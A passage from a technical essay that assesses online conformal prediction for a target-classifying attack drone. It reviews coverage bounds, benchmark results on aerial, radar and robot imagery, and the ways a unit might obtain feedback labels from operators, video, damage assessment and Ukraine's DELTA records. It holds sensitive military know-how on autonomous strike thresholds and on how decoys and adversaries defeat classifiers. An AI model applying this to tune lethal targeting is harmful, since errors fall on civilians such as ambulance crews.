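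For scores between 0 and 1, the regret on any interval of k rounds is at most 15√(k(ln T + 1)). A threshold between 0 and 1 can't lose more than 0.9 in a round, so this bound is uninformative for records shorter than about 2,500 rounds. The coverage bounds are even weaker. The gradient-descent method used as each expert, run on its own at α = 0.1, is guaranteed to come within ten percentage points of the target coverage only after about 10²⁰ rounds. Adaptive conformal inference with a step size of 0.05 has the same guarantee after about 190 rounds. The full algorithm's coverage bound applies to a randomised variant and depends on how smoothly the experts' weights change.

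The main experiment used 5,111 time series, each with 120 test points. The table shows results for the 4,227 daily series with a 90% target and two forecasting models. The worst window is the stretch of 20 points with the largest gap between coverage and target, averaged over all series.

| Method | Boosted trees: coverage | Worst window | Prophet model: coverage | Worst window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
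| Split conformal prediction | 76.9% | 46.6 points | 59.9% | 61.4 points |
| Weights that favour recent data | 81.8% | 42.0 points | 71.5% | 55.9 points |
| Competing step sizes, adjusting αₜ | 84.6% | 30.8 points | 76.7% | 39.7 points |
| Competing step sizes, adjusting the threshold | 87.5% | 24.0 points | 86.6% | 21.0 points |
| Strongly adaptive method | 86.9% | 21.3 points | 86.7% | 17.2 points |

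Much of the improvement over competing step sizes came from adjusting the threshold directly. Adjusting the working level can only set the threshold to a past score or to infinity, whereas direct adjustment can raise it gradually above every past score. Bhatnagar and colleagues found this most helpful when the underlying model was poor. Some of the remaining gap is due to chance, because even if misses were independent and had a probability of exactly 10%, the miss rate in at least one window of 20 would usually be more than ten percentage points off target.

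They also ran an image test that resembles the drone's problem. A standard classifier labelled photographs in 200 classes while the images switched between clean and severely corrupted every 500 rounds. Coverage over 100 images stayed closest to 90% for the strongly adaptive method and its basic expert run alone, especially just after each change. All the methods except split conformal prediction produced sets of similar size.

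### Steps that shrink

Angelopoulos and colleagues address the opposite problem, which is that a constant step keeps moving the threshold even when the data have not changed. They shrink the step size over time, for instance as t^(−0.6). If the rounds are independent draws from one distribution, the threshold converges to the ideal value and, for continuous scores, the probability of coverage in each new round converges to 90%. This extends the guarantee from the long-run average to the next vehicle, but only for stable data.

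Long-run coverage still holds on arbitrary sequences, but with a weaker bound. For scores between 0 and 1, the gap between actual and target coverage after T rounds is at most 2/T^0.4, which is 12.6 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and one point after about 570,000. With a constant step of 0.05, the gap is at most one point after 2,100 rounds.

The method also reacts slowly to late changes. By round 10,000 the step has fallen to 0.004, so each miss raises the threshold by only 0.0036. If the threshold is 0.72 and the enemy introduces decoys that score 0.98, the drone misses 73 in a row before it covers one. With a constant step of 0.05, it would miss six. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore allow the step to increase again when the data seem to have shifted, and prove a coverage bound that still shrinks if such resets are rare enough and the steps don't become too small. Someone still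 has to notice the shift, which can take many misses when the new decoys look just like tanks.

In their test on electricity demand in New South Wales, the shrinking step kept coverage at each moment close to 90%. With a fixed step, coverage swung widely, as it had on the ImageNet photographs.

### Updates from control engineering

Engineers often steer a machine with a PID controller, which responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the direction in which things are heading. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) applies this idea to the threshold:

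qₜ₊₁ = gₜ + η(errₜ − α) + rₜ(E).

- The term η(errₜ − α) is the familiar correction after each round.
- E is the number of misses so far minus the target number, and rₜ turns this accumulated excess into a further correction.
- gₜ is a forecast of the next suitable threshold from a separate model called a scorecaster. Without a scorecaster, gₜ is simply the current threshold.

A drone's scorecaster might learn that scores rise every evening as the light fades, and raise the threshold before the first miss. The forecast can be wrong, so the long-run guarantee relies on rₜ, which becomes infinite when misses exceed the target by enough, forcing the next set to contain every label. *Relevance-Aware Thresholding in Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2025) gives the usual choice for rₜ, a tangent function with a constant C that the user sets. With C = 0.1, it takes 23 more misses than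 the target allows to trigger a full set at round 1,000. This number grows with the number of rounds, but more slowly.

The guarantee assumes only that scores are bounded (*Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Conformal Prediction*, 2025). That study left out the scorecaster because its main model could already learn from incoming data. A unit that retrains its classifier often might reasonably do the same. An enemy could also exploit a weapon's scorecaster. If it has learned that mornings are easy, the enemy can bring out new decoys in the morning.

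### Coverage within groups

None of these methods prevents misses from concentrating on one kind of image. Bastani and colleagues let the user name groups in advance, such as night images, snow images and images from one sector, and the groups can overlap. Their algorithm, MVP, divides the possible thresholds into narrow bands and tracks coverage for each combination of band and group. It uses these records to choose the next threshold so that coverage in every combination approaches the target, a guarantee the cheating rule can't satisfy. For a combination with n rounds, the gap shrinks roughly like 1/√n, about as fast as chance variation allows.

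MVP adapts slowly to changes because it uses the whole record. Gibbs and Candès tested a version without groups on their stock data and found that it often behaved almost as if its level were fixed.

Ramalingam and colleagues propose a faster alternative that keeps one correction per group and adds up those that apply. Suppose the corrections are 0.60 for all images, 0.10 for night and 0.15 for snow. A snowy night image gets a threshold of 0.85, and a daytime image on bare ground gets 0.60. If the drone's prediction set for the snowy night image leaves out the true answer, all three corrections rise by 0.9 times the step size.

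They compared it with MVP on stock volatility, the aerofoil data and incomes of 52,794 people, using up to 20 groups. Coverage within groups reached 90% much sooner than with MVP, which didn't fully converge for some small groups. The proven bound is far weaker. With three groups and 1,000 rounds, it allows a coverage gap of 65 percentage points in a group of 100.

The comparison used a step size of 1, which is extreme for scores between 0 and 1. With a single group and a true label that always scores 0.3, the threshold would drop from 1.1 to 0.2 in steps of 0.1, miss once, and jump back to 1.1. That gives exactly 90% coverage, but the sets range from every label to very few, much like those of the cheating rule. Ramalingam and colleagues acknowledge that the regret guarantee is empty for a constant step. They measured how quickly coverage converged, and such swings do well on that measure.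 A developer should check set sizes before adopting such a large step.

### Sets chosen for the decision

Recent work tries to remove the remaining tuning and react sooner. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) attributes slow adaptation to how most methods train and update. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines PID updates with weighted experts.

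*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (Wang, Zhou and Dobriban, 2026) is the later work most relevant to a weapon, because it accounts for what the user does with the prediction set. Earlier online methods treat all omissions of the true label alike, although leaving out "ambulance" may be far worse than leaving out "decoy".

Their method builds on a rule for choosing an action from a prediction set. The rule scores each action by its worst loss among the labels in the set. If a label outside the set would be worse, the rule adds the difference multiplied by β, the assumed chance that the true label is outside the set. It then picks the action with the lowest score. Suppose striking an ambulance has a loss of 100, holding fire on a tank or truck has a loss of 1, and correct actions have no loss. If the set is {truck} and β = 0.1, striking scores 0.1 × 100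 = 10 and holding fire scores 1, so the drone holds fire. It would strike only if β were below 0.01. With these losses, a 90% coverage target (β = 0.1) would never lead to a strike, even when the set contains only one label.

Long-run coverage doesn't give β for any particular round, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from the classifier's probabilities and correct the estimate for each label as outcomes arrive. In each round, they compare sets of different sizes and choose the one whose action has the lowest estimated loss. A shared correction, updated after every round, keeps the overall miss rate near its target, and the gap between them shrinks in proportion to 1/T on any sequence, as in the original method.

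On four time-series problems, including electricity prices, the average loss was lower than with any of the alternatives tested. The alternatives included acting directly on the predicted probabilities and acting on sets from adaptive conformal inference. The bound on the loss is weaker than the one on coverage because it depends on how accurate the estimated probabilities are. For a weapon, someone would also have to assign a number to the harm of hitting an ambulance. A procurement office may be reluctant to do so, but letting a weapon strike whenever the set excludes "ambulance" implicitly assigns one too.

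### A munition that classifies once

A one-way attack drone classifies one target, strikes it and is destroyed. Its own coverage is therefore either 0% or 100%, and it cannot use the correction that follows an error. Long-run coverage can only describe a fleet of munitions that share a threshold, and only if the result of each attack updates the threshold for later attacks.

Suppose such a fleet has 100 engagements a night for ten nights, and each engagement begins when a munition forms a prediction set. Ten of the vehicles each night are ambulances. The sets miss the true label in 100 of the 1,000 engagements.

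| Where the 100 misses fall | Overall coverage | Coverage on the worst night | Coverage on ambulances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten each night, one of them an ambulance | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| All on one night | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| All on ambulances | 90% | 90% | 0% |

Every row meets the 90% target exactly. On exchangeable data, the errors of online conformal prediction are independent from one step to the next, as the review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) explains. The second row would therefore be practically impossible, and even a night with 20 misses would have a chance of only about one in 500. On an arbitrary sequence, the errors need not be independent.

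Adaptive conformal inference itself can produce the second row, because a long period without misses allows a long run of them later. At a step size of 0.005, nine nights of easily identified vehicles are enough to allow 100 consecutive misses on the tenth.

Sharing a threshold tightens the bound for the fleet but hides differences between units. With one threshold and a step size of 0.005, the fleet can have at most 21 misses above its target of 100. If ten units each keep their own threshold and see 100 vehicles, each can have up to 21 extra misses, or 210 in total. But under a shared threshold, one unit in a difficult sector may miss half its vehicles while the others miss very few, so its commander can't rely on the fleet's average.

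### What defenders of the guarantee can answer

No method can promise more than long-run coverage without making assumptions. If a set leaves out any label, an enemy who can predict the set can present a vehicle of that class. A guarantee for each round would therefore be as useless as the guarantee for a particular image discussed earlier, because the sets would have to contain nearly every label on average. Methods with long-run coverage avoid this because they can make errors in individual rounds and correct for them later.

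Defenders can also point out that simple changes rule out the worst rows of the table. With a step size of 0.05, adaptive conformal inference can miss at most 31 times in any 100 consecutive rounds, so it can't miss all 100 vehicles in a night. However, this step size produces the unstable sets described earlier. If the danger is a visible condition such as snow or darkness, the group methods apply.

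Ambulances need a different remedy, because a group must be known before the prediction and a vehicle's true class isn't. The drone can keep a separate threshold for each label and update the "ambulance" threshold only after a vehicle turns out to be an ambulance. The ordinary proof then applies to the sequence of ambulances alone. Starting from 0.72 with a step size of 0.05, the fleet would miss at most 16 of the 100 ambulances instead of all of them. This seems a clear improvement for any protected class whose members can be identified afterwards.

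A similar approach can address misses among the sets that lead to a strike. Ramalingam and colleagues cite work by Noarov and others on coverage among sets of a given size, or among rounds in which the user takes a given action. A developer could therefore require 90% coverage among the single-label sets alone, which would rule out the dangerous version of the cheating rule.

These refinements work only for categories that someone has thought of and that have enough labelled rounds. Nobody can set up a group for a decoy the enemy hasn't yet shown. By the 1/√n rule, a group of 25 vehicles leaves an uncertainty of roughly 20 percentage points, even before multiplying by the constants. None of these methods gives a useful guarantee for the smallest group, one munition on one night. An operator who wants a probability for that strike has to assume that tonight's vehicles resemble those in the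 record.

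## Results on aerial, radar and robot imagery

Defence researchers have tried conformal prediction on satellite, drone and radar images, but the experiments that compare methods for handling changing conditions use civilian photographs or robots.

### Satellite, drone and radar images

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory became interested in conformal prediction partly because of Tyche, a 150 kg satellite that UK Space Command launched in August 2024. Tyche photographs the ground by day, processes the images in orbit and has limited bandwidth for sending them down. *Application of Conformal Prediction to Aerial and Satellite Images* (Copley, Finlay and Hiett, 2024) tested the method on two small object detectors, one trained on satellite images with a resolution of 3.5 metres and the other on drone pictures of floating objects.

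A detector has to find objects before anything can classify them, so one of the errors controlled was the share of real objects the detector misses. The detector proposes thousands of boxes per image, and a calibrated cut-off determines which to keep. The error limits tested were 10%, 20% and 30% on the drone pictures, but 30%, 40% and 50% on the satellite images. One likely reason for such high limits is that both detectors gave some real objects scores close to zero. A cut-off low enough to catch nearly all of them would also leave the analyst with far too many false boxes, much as a classifier can reach its target by returning every label.

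Copley and colleagues propose using the method in the checks a model must pass before it is released for operations. This is sensible, because the guarantee holds only while new images resemble the calibration images, but it leaves open what happens after release. They list monitoring satellite data for drift that would prompt retraining as future work.

For radar, Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024), in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, address targets of a class the classifier has never seen, which the four-class drone example leaves out. (SAR is synthetic-aperture radar, which builds an image from many radar echoes, and ATR is automatic target recognition.) They used only a small amount of measured data for training and calibration, corrected the classifier's confidences for known and unknown classes, and built prediction sets from the results.

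Any conformal method has trouble with classes missing from its label set. If the enemy fields a rocket launcher, no set drawn from tank, truck, ambulance and decoy can contain the right answer, however high the threshold. Adding an "unknown" label helps, but its threshold depends on the unknown objects the developers had, and the next one may look quite different.

Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, tested the method on very few images. The data were single frames from drone videos showing seven kinds of event, such as floods, landslides and traffic collisions, with 386 images for training, 261 for calibration and 112 for testing. With a small network, a 90% target and the usual score of 1 minus the softmax output, coverage averaged 91% and the sets averaged 1.75 labels. Over 50 random splits, coverage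 had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and once fell to 83%, about the variation expected from chance alone with so few images.

The study also tested a cumulative score, APS, which adds up the softmax outputs from the most likely label down to the candidate label. For the drone image with outputs of 0.51 for tank, 0.36 for decoy, 0.09 for truck and 0.04 for ambulance, the cumulative scores are 0.51, 0.87, 0.96 and 1. In the study, APS gave 95% coverage with an average of 2.48 labels per prediction set.

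These are good results for so little data, but the study did not test any shift, because it made each split by shuffling a single collection. Some of the labels were also doubtful. For example, one picture labelled "landslide" could also have shown construction work or earthquake damage.

### Coverage loss without correction

Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, measured the effect of leaving the threshold uncorrected when the data change. They set the threshold on half of ImageNet's validation photographs, with a 90% coverage target, and reused it on altered collections. The table compares an older network, ResNet-50, with a stronger one, ViT-B, using the ordinary softmax score.

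| Test images | ResNet-50: coverage | Set size | ViT-B: coverage | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as calibration | 89.9% | 2.05 | 90.0% | 1.19 |
| New photographs collected to match the originals | 80.9% | 2.46 | 80.5% | 1.22 |
| Low contrast, average of five levels | 51.2% | 2.66 | 68.2% | 1.04 |
| Motion blur, average of five levels | 52.8% | 3.10 | 71.8% | 1.16 |
| Drawings, cartoons and other renderings | 50.4% | 3.37 | 58.1% | 0.95 |
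| Photographs chosen because ResNet-50 gets them wrong | 2.9% | 3.08 | 48.6% | 1.20 |

The second row is perhaps the most worrying, because coverage fell by nine points even though the people who collected those photographs followed the original procedure as closely as they could. The stronger network did no better on these photographs, although it lost much less coverage on the other collections. At the worst level of low contrast, coverage was 7.3% for ResNet-50 and 28.0% for ViT-B.

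An operator watching only set size would not have noticed most of this. On the renderings, ViT-B's sets shrank from an average of 1.19 labels to 0.95, yet they left out the true label 42% of the time. Under the drone's rules, many of these errors would count as clear identifications.

Set size can still serve as an alarm with some networks. In *Onboard Out-of-Calibration Detection of Deep Learning Models using Conformal Prediction*, Bhattacharjee and Jung (2024) added sensor noise to satellite images of ten types of land use, using the cumulative score and a 95% target. The average set from ResNet-50 grew from 1.25 labels to 4.44 under the mildest Gaussian noise and 7.68 under the strongest. InceptionV3 stayed confident whatever the noise, and its average set size went from 1.01 to 1.09 and then down to 0.96. They measured set sizes and not coverage, but the result shows that a developer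 must test such an alarm on the particular network.

The cumulative score keeps coverage higher under shift but produces larger sets. In Kasa and Taylor's test on the renderings, it raised ViT-B's coverage from 58.1% to 83.6%, with sets averaging 27 labels. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) found the same trade-off in newer networks pretrained on very large image collections. Overall coverage stayed at or near the target on most altered collections, but the sets became much larger, and coverage of the weakest class could still fall to zero.

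### Correction with and without field labels

*Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) followed up the 2023 study with a correction that needs only unlabelled images. It measures the classifier's uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when the softmax outputs are spread more evenly over the labels. The method takes a high percentile of the entropy across the new images (the 90th for a 90% target) and multiplies every softmax output by that value or its square, but never by less than 1. More labels therefore pass the old threshold when uncertainty is generally high. A second version also adjusts the network to lower the entropy of its outputs on the new images.

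The second version, with the squared factor, raised coverage on satellite images from 87% to 94%, but the average set grew from 6.2 to 16.4 labels. On ImageNet renderings, coverage rose from 50% to 80%, and the average set grew from 3.4 to 16.1 labels.

Kasa and colleagues also compared it with online methods that received the true label after every prediction. The photographs came from 1,000 classes, their corruption gradually changed between mild and severe, and the target coverage was 90%.

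| Method | Field labels | Coverage | Average set size | Coverage gap in the worst 128 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard split method | none | 59% | 3.1 | 70 points |
| Competing step sizes | every round | 90% | 101 | 7 points |
| Strongly adaptive method | every round | 79% | 145 | 24 points |
| Entropy scaling | none | 84% | 36.6 | 35 points |
| Entropy scaling and network adjustment | none | 88% | 22.4 | 20 points |

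The competing step sizes reached the target coverage and kept the worst local gap small, but a prediction set of 101 labels hardly identifies anything. Those methods only moved a threshold on a network that could no longer classify the images well, whereas the method in the last row also improved the network. A unit that had the true labels for all those images could also retrain the network, so the table doesn't show that true labels have little value.

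The strongly adaptive method's 79% is surprising because the method did so well on corrupted photographs in the tests by Bhatnagar and colleagues. How online methods rank evidently depends on details of the test.

Entropy scaling has no coverage guarantee, and it would do little against the inflatable tanks. The classifier is confident about them, so the entropy stays low and the multiplier stays near 1. With four classes, entropy cannot exceed 1.39, so the squared factor cannot exceed 1.92. Even at that maximum, the lowest softmax output that passes the drone's threshold would fall only from 0.28 to about 0.15, which still excludes the label "decoy", whose output on these images is 0.02.

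### Search-and-rescue robots

The most direct comparison of standard, weighted and adaptive methods is *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, an August 2026 workshop paper by Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues. They studied software for a four-legged search-and-rescue robot ("SAR" in the title means search and rescue, not synthetic aperture radar). They calibrated the software on computer-generated images of a disaster arena and tested it on photographs of the real arena.

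The main model is a brain-inspired network called BCPNN, which classifies small square image patches as ground, grass, gravel, wood or background. The calibration set had 16,673 simulated patches, and the test sets had 8,058 simulated and 11,413 real ones. The table shows coverage and average set size on the real patches.

| Method | Field labels | Target 95% | Target 90% | Target 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
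| Standard split method | none | 100%, 5.00 labels | 100%, 5.00 | 100%, 5.00 |
| Weighted method | none | 100%, 5.00 | 100%, 5.00 | 100%, 5.00 |
| Split method with softened outputs | none | 100%, 5.00 | 93.0%, 4.03 | 79.4%, 2.53 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | every patch | 95.7%, 4.22 | 90.7%, 3.52 | 80.6%, 2.53 |

The standard and weighted methods returned all five labels for every patch because the network is almost always nearly certain, although it is wrong about 40% of the time. All four methods used the cumulative score, a running total of the network's outputs. If the network gives "grass" an output of almost exactly 1, the total is about 1 from the first label onward, so all five labels score about 1. In the calibration data, 87% of scores were within a ten-millionth of 1, so the threshold came out as 1 and every label passed.

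The standard method returned full sets on the simulated test patches as well as the real ones, so the move from simulation to reality did not cause them. The shift was also mild. Accuracy fell from 60.4% to 58.1%, and chance could explain the difference because the patches came from only 52 simulated and 72 real images.

Weighting could not have helped. The largest estimated weight on a calibration patch was only about 11 times the smallest. Even if every score clearly below 1 had received the largest weight and all the others the smallest, those lower scores would have made up at most 61% of the total weight, and the easiest target requires 80%. The experiment is therefore not evidence against weighting in general, since a fair test would need a classifier whose scores vary.

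Adaptive conformal inference escapes the problem because sets containing every label never miss, so its threshold keeps falling until it drops below 1 and the sets begin to exclude labels. The researchers used a step size of 0.01, and halving it changed coverage by less than a percentage point. After each patch, the method received the true terrain type, taken from outlines that people had drawn on the photographs. The results exclude the first 1,000 patches, which served as a warm-up. The researchers had removed patches without one clearly dominant terrain type, so the feedback was cleaner than a robot would get outdoors.

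Argüello Ron and colleagues describe the adaptive sets as informative at all three targets, but this is true only compared with full sets. No test patch had "background" as its true label, so a rule that always returned the four terrain types would have covered every patch. At the 95% target, that rule would have used fewer labels than the adaptive method, which averaged 4.22. At the 90% target, a rule that ignored the images could return those four labels for 90.7% of patches and an empty set for the rest. Its sets would average 3.63 labels, barely more than the adaptive method's 3.52. The adaptive method clearly beats such a rule only at the 80% target, where its sets average 2.53 labels and the rule's would average 3.22.

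At that target, softening the network's outputs worked about equally well without any field labels. Softening divides the logarithms of the outputs by a constant, here about 12, which spreads the probability over more labels before scoring. The researchers recommend softening the outputs first and then updating the threshold online, but they did not test this combination. Developers of an overconfident classifier should probably try softening, or a different score, before collecting field labels.

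An early version of the software also had a rounding error that pushed some running totals above 1 by about a ten-millionth, which wrongly removed the last label from some prediction sets. Fixing it changed the reported coverage of the standard and weighted methods by two to nine percentage points.

The researchers also examined a second model, a YOLO network that outlines terrain and objects, but did not build prediction sets for it. Its accuracy rose in the real arena from 54.0% to 98.5%, but this counts only the pixels that the model labelled, and their share of the scene fell from 6.0% to 1.0%. Prediction sets for those pixels would give no information about the other 99%. Similarly, if the drone's detector missed an ambulance parked beside a tank, there would be no prediction set for the ambulance.

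### How far these tests are from combat

Limited searches of the open literature on radar targets and drone imagery found no test of a weighted or adaptive conformal method on combat data. Armed forces may have run such tests without publishing them.

The available experiments replay fixed collections of images, which do not change in response to the predictions as an enemy's behavior would. The long-run coverage bound for adaptive conformal inference would still hold against such an enemy, but set sizes and short-term coverage might differ from those measured on blurred photographs.

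Blur and noise are also fairly easy to handle, because they don't change the true label and often make a classifier less certain. A good decoy is harder because it changes the true label without making the classifier less certain.

The online methods in these tests also received the correct label after every prediction, which would seldom happen for a weapon in war. A more realistic test would calibrate on one month of battlefield images, then run through the following months in order, revealing only the labels the unit obtained, on the dates it obtained them.

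## What labels a deployed weapon system can obtain

To get feedback labels, a unit in the field has to find out what each vehicle was, usually from a distance and sometimes after the vehicle has burned. It can ask the operator, review video from the weapon or a second drone, wait for analysts to assess the damage, or send someone to look at the wreck. Armed forces developed most of these checks to learn whether a strike worked, and a report of a successful hit often doesn't identify the object, which is the label a conformal method requires.

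### The operator's decision

When the four-class drone refers an image to its operator and the operator names the object, the software gets a label within seconds and with little extra effort. But the operator judges much the same picture as the classifier, so a good decoy can fool both. Suppose the prediction set is {tank, truck} and the operator calls an inflatable tank a tank. The method then records that the set covered the true class when it should record a miss. An enemy can therefore corrupt these labels by building better decoys, without access to any computer.

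A veto is harder to interpret than an approval. The operator may refuse a strike because the vehicle looks like an ambulance, because civilians are standing near it, or because the picture is too blurred to judge. The software should therefore ask the operator what the object is separately from whether to strike it. The operator also never sees images whose prediction set contains only one label, because the drone engages those targets without requesting confirmation. These images include inflatable tanks given the set {tank}, which are the errors a unit most needs to find.

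Phil Haun flew 28 combat missions over Kosovo in 1999 in an A-10 attack aircraft, and in 2010 he went back to check six of his strikes. *Attacking Fielded Forces* (Haun, 2019) reports that local witnesses confirmed his account wherever he had seen the target itself. The exception was a long metal barn, where he had relied on indirect evidence. Intelligence had placed Serbian tanks in the village, and muddy tracks from heavy vehicles led to the barn from freshly dug earth banks. After the bombs fell, the barn gave off the same yellowish-green smoke that other pilots had reported the day before from a building where a surveillance drone had seen Serbian vehicles hide.

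Haun believed for more than ten years that he had destroyed armour, until the farmer's family told him that the tanks had left the day before the attack and that the barn had held a tractor, a car and 60 sheep. Although each of his clues was accurate, a feedback system would have stored the wrong label, "tank", for 11 years, with smoke as supporting evidence. Haun calls his sample anecdotal, and he could visit only sites near main roads, away from the areas where the Serbs had put many of their decoys.

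### Video from the weapon and from a second drone

The camera on an attack drone gives the closest view of the target before impact. At a few metres, a reviewer may notice a seam or a missing track that wasn't visible at the range where the classifier made its decision. Weapon video is therefore good evidence of what the target was, but it ends at impact and doesn't show the result of the strike. Older weapons generally returned less video. Haun's Maverick missiles stopped sending it when they left the aircraft, although some guided bombs transmitted until they hit.

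The link also has to survive jamming. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the British defence ministry particularly wants drones that keep working when communications are degraded. A weapon that relies on its classifier because it has lost contact with its operator cannot send back the frames that would show whether the classifier was right. Labels will therefore be missing most often in the sectors with the heaviest jamming, where the enemy may also have its best equipment and decoys.

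A second drone can film the aftermath of a strike from a distance. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) describes a pair of videos in which the attack drone's picture cuts out as it reaches a soldier and a surveillance drone then films his body. The aftermath can also help to identify a vehicle. Ammunition exploding inside it is strong evidence that it was real, and Haun gives the pilots' rule of thumb that a target was probably a decoy if it disappeared when struck. If the vehicle neither explodes nor collapses, a reviewer has much less evidence. Haun reported most of his 73 strikes as hits and only three as kills, because he wanted to see a direct hit and secondary explosions before claiming a kill.

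Both kinds of video leave out every object the drone didn't attack, and the second kind also leaves out attacks that no other drone filmed. An enemy decoy that burns convincingly can deceive a reviewer. The unit's own soldiers can also deceive a reviewer by uploading the wrong clip or an old one, and they may have a reason to, since both armies pay for filmed hits. A Ukrainian military spokesman quoted by UNITED24 Media said that Russian drone crews receive 25,000 roubles for each successful strike on personnel if another drone films it.

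### Battle damage assessment

Battle damage assessment is the military process of estimating what a strike hit and what it did. Analysts compare the crew's report with cockpit video, satellite and aerial images, intercepted signals and human sources, so they can correct an operator's mistake using evidence the operator didn't have.

Battle damage assessments are seldom quick enough, and they never cover everything. GAO's *Military Operations* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that in the 1991 Gulf War analysts had assessed only 41% of the strategic targets the office examined. In Iraq in 2003, assessments still could not keep up with the fighting. The US command responsible for the region normally had three to five people on this work. It raised the number to about 60 for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, but that was a fraction of what it thought it needed, and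 many of the new staff had no training. During the Afghan campaign it received mission reports in at least 23 formats, which would make it hard for software to match each report to an earlier prediction.

*Battle Damage Assessment* (Diehl and Sloan, 2005) describes a US programme that tried to speed up damage assessment, mainly in exercises in Korea. Diehl and Sloan saw delays of up to four hours in posting assessments to a shared website, and a 24-hour backlog of mission reports caused by two incompatible versions of a message format. Analysts relied almost entirely on images, although the exercise could generate reports from more than 50 other kinds of source. Relying on images is a particular weakness where decoys are common, because decoy-makers work hardest on appearance.

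Diehl and Sloan also describe constant competition for aircraft and sensors between the people looking for tomorrow's targets and the people checking today's strikes. Some commanders avoid the conflict by accepting a predicted result, on the grounds that a precise weapon will almost certainly have hit what it was aimed at. That may be sensible when planning the next attack, but it doesn't provide a label, because the prediction assumes that the target was what the crew thought it was, and the feedback should test that assumption.

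### Wreckage

Ground inspection gives the best evidence of a target's identity, because someone standing next to a wreck can tell a steel vehicle from a rubber decoy. It is also the slowest method, since inspectors first have to reach the site, and an army that isn't advancing may never do so. In Kosovo, inspections began in early July 1999, about four weeks after the last strikes and three months after the first. Until inspectors arrive, the enemy controls the evidence and can tow away a damaged tank or the remains of a decoy. Inspectors also have nothing to examine when the weapon did not attack a vehicle.

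### The Ukrainian records

Ukraine has the richest known collection of strike records. Its battle-management system, DELTA, merges drone video, satellite data and unit reports into one shared map. Under the Army of Drones Bonus programme, also called ePoints, units upload video of their hits to DELTA. Specialists at Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency, check the videos, and the units earn points to spend on drones and other equipment.

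| Record | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Verified drone hits | 2025 | 819,737 |
| | January 2026 | 105,798 |
| | June 2026 | 200,218 |
| | October 2026 | 257,264 |
| | 2026 up to 19 November | over 2 million |
| Results of completed drone missions | September 2026 | 1.8 million |
| Annotated battlefield images | total in autumn 2026 | about 5 million |

These are the government's own counts. The January and June figures come from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, which also mentions 820,000 reports of engagements over the past year. The President of Ukraine (2026) gave a matching total of nearly 820,000 targets for calendar 2025. The October figure comes from *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026), which adds that a hit does not necessarily mean the drone destroyed its target. Ukrinform's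 *Сили оборони цьогоріч уразили дронами понад 2 мільйони ворожих цілей* (2026) carries the ministry's statement on the first two million hits of the year.

At October's rate, reviewers have to check about 8,300 hits a day. If each check takes five minutes, which is only a guess, the work would require 86 people on eight-hour shifts. This is a far larger effort than the US assessments of the early 2000s, and suggests that a country that routinely reviews video can overcome much of the old shortage of analysts.

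Most of the hits have little to do with classifying vehicles. UNITED24 Media's partial breakdown for 2025 lists 240,000 hits on personnel, 62,000 on light vehicles, 32,000 on drones and 29,000 on heavy equipment. Heavy equipment made up 3.5% of all hits, or about 80 a day across the whole front. That would be enough for the audit described earlier if the hits were a fair sample of the vehicles the classifier sees. None of the four categories covers decoys, and the safety of a set like {tank} depends on that class.

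The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine's Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026) reports that troops entered the 1.8 million mission results in Mission Control, a DELTA module that replaced paper forms. Missions recorded there include reconnaissance, mine-laying, supply and evacuation as well as strikes, according to *Two months of Mission Control*. October had the most verified hits of any month so far, so at most about one in seven September entries can have been a verified hit. The other entries could be valuable for calibration, because a reconnaissance flight may identify vehicles that nobody attacked.

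Official sources give no figure for the time between a strike and its verification. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine (2026) says commanders can see results within minutes of someone entering the data, but those minutes don't include the time a crew takes to upload its video or a reviewer takes to watch it.

### Strike records, training images and feedback

One attack can produce a strike record, an annotated training image and a feedback label, which people easily confuse. For example, a drone may return the prediction set {tank} and attack, after which a second drone films the burning vehicle.

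The strike record contains the unit, time, place, weapon and an entry such as "tank, destroyed". Ukraine uses such records to reward units and compare weapons.

An annotated training image is a video frame in which someone has marked an object and labeled it, for example as "tank". The Avengers collection holds about five million of these, mostly from DELTA. Livingstone reports that the ministry removes identifying information and delays the data's release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. Frames kept out of training could serve as calibration data, but an annotator who sees only the image will label a convincing decoy "tank". The delay also means that outside developers get images of older decoys rather than current ones.

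A feedback label is useful only if someone can match it with the classifier's output for the same object before the strike. The drone or its control station therefore has to save the image or its scores, the prediction set, the threshold and the model version, along with a number that links them to the later report. Without these records, even two million verified hits provide no feedback on the classifier. The ministry's accounts of DELTA describe hits, units and missions but don't mention stored predictions.

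Ukraine runs a classifier, Avengers, on live video. DELTA carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, and Avengers analyses over 100,000 a month, according to Averre. If both figures count streams the same way, Avengers processes fewer than one in twenty. *Data-driven warfare* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reports that it detects equipment in 2.2 seconds on average, with 70% accuracy. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) instead gives 70% as the share of enemy targets that such systems help to identify in real time, which is a different quantity. Calculating accuracy requires true labels for some sample, so a little feedback probably exists, but an overall accuracy figure isn't enough to update a threshold after each prediction.

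### How the points affect the record

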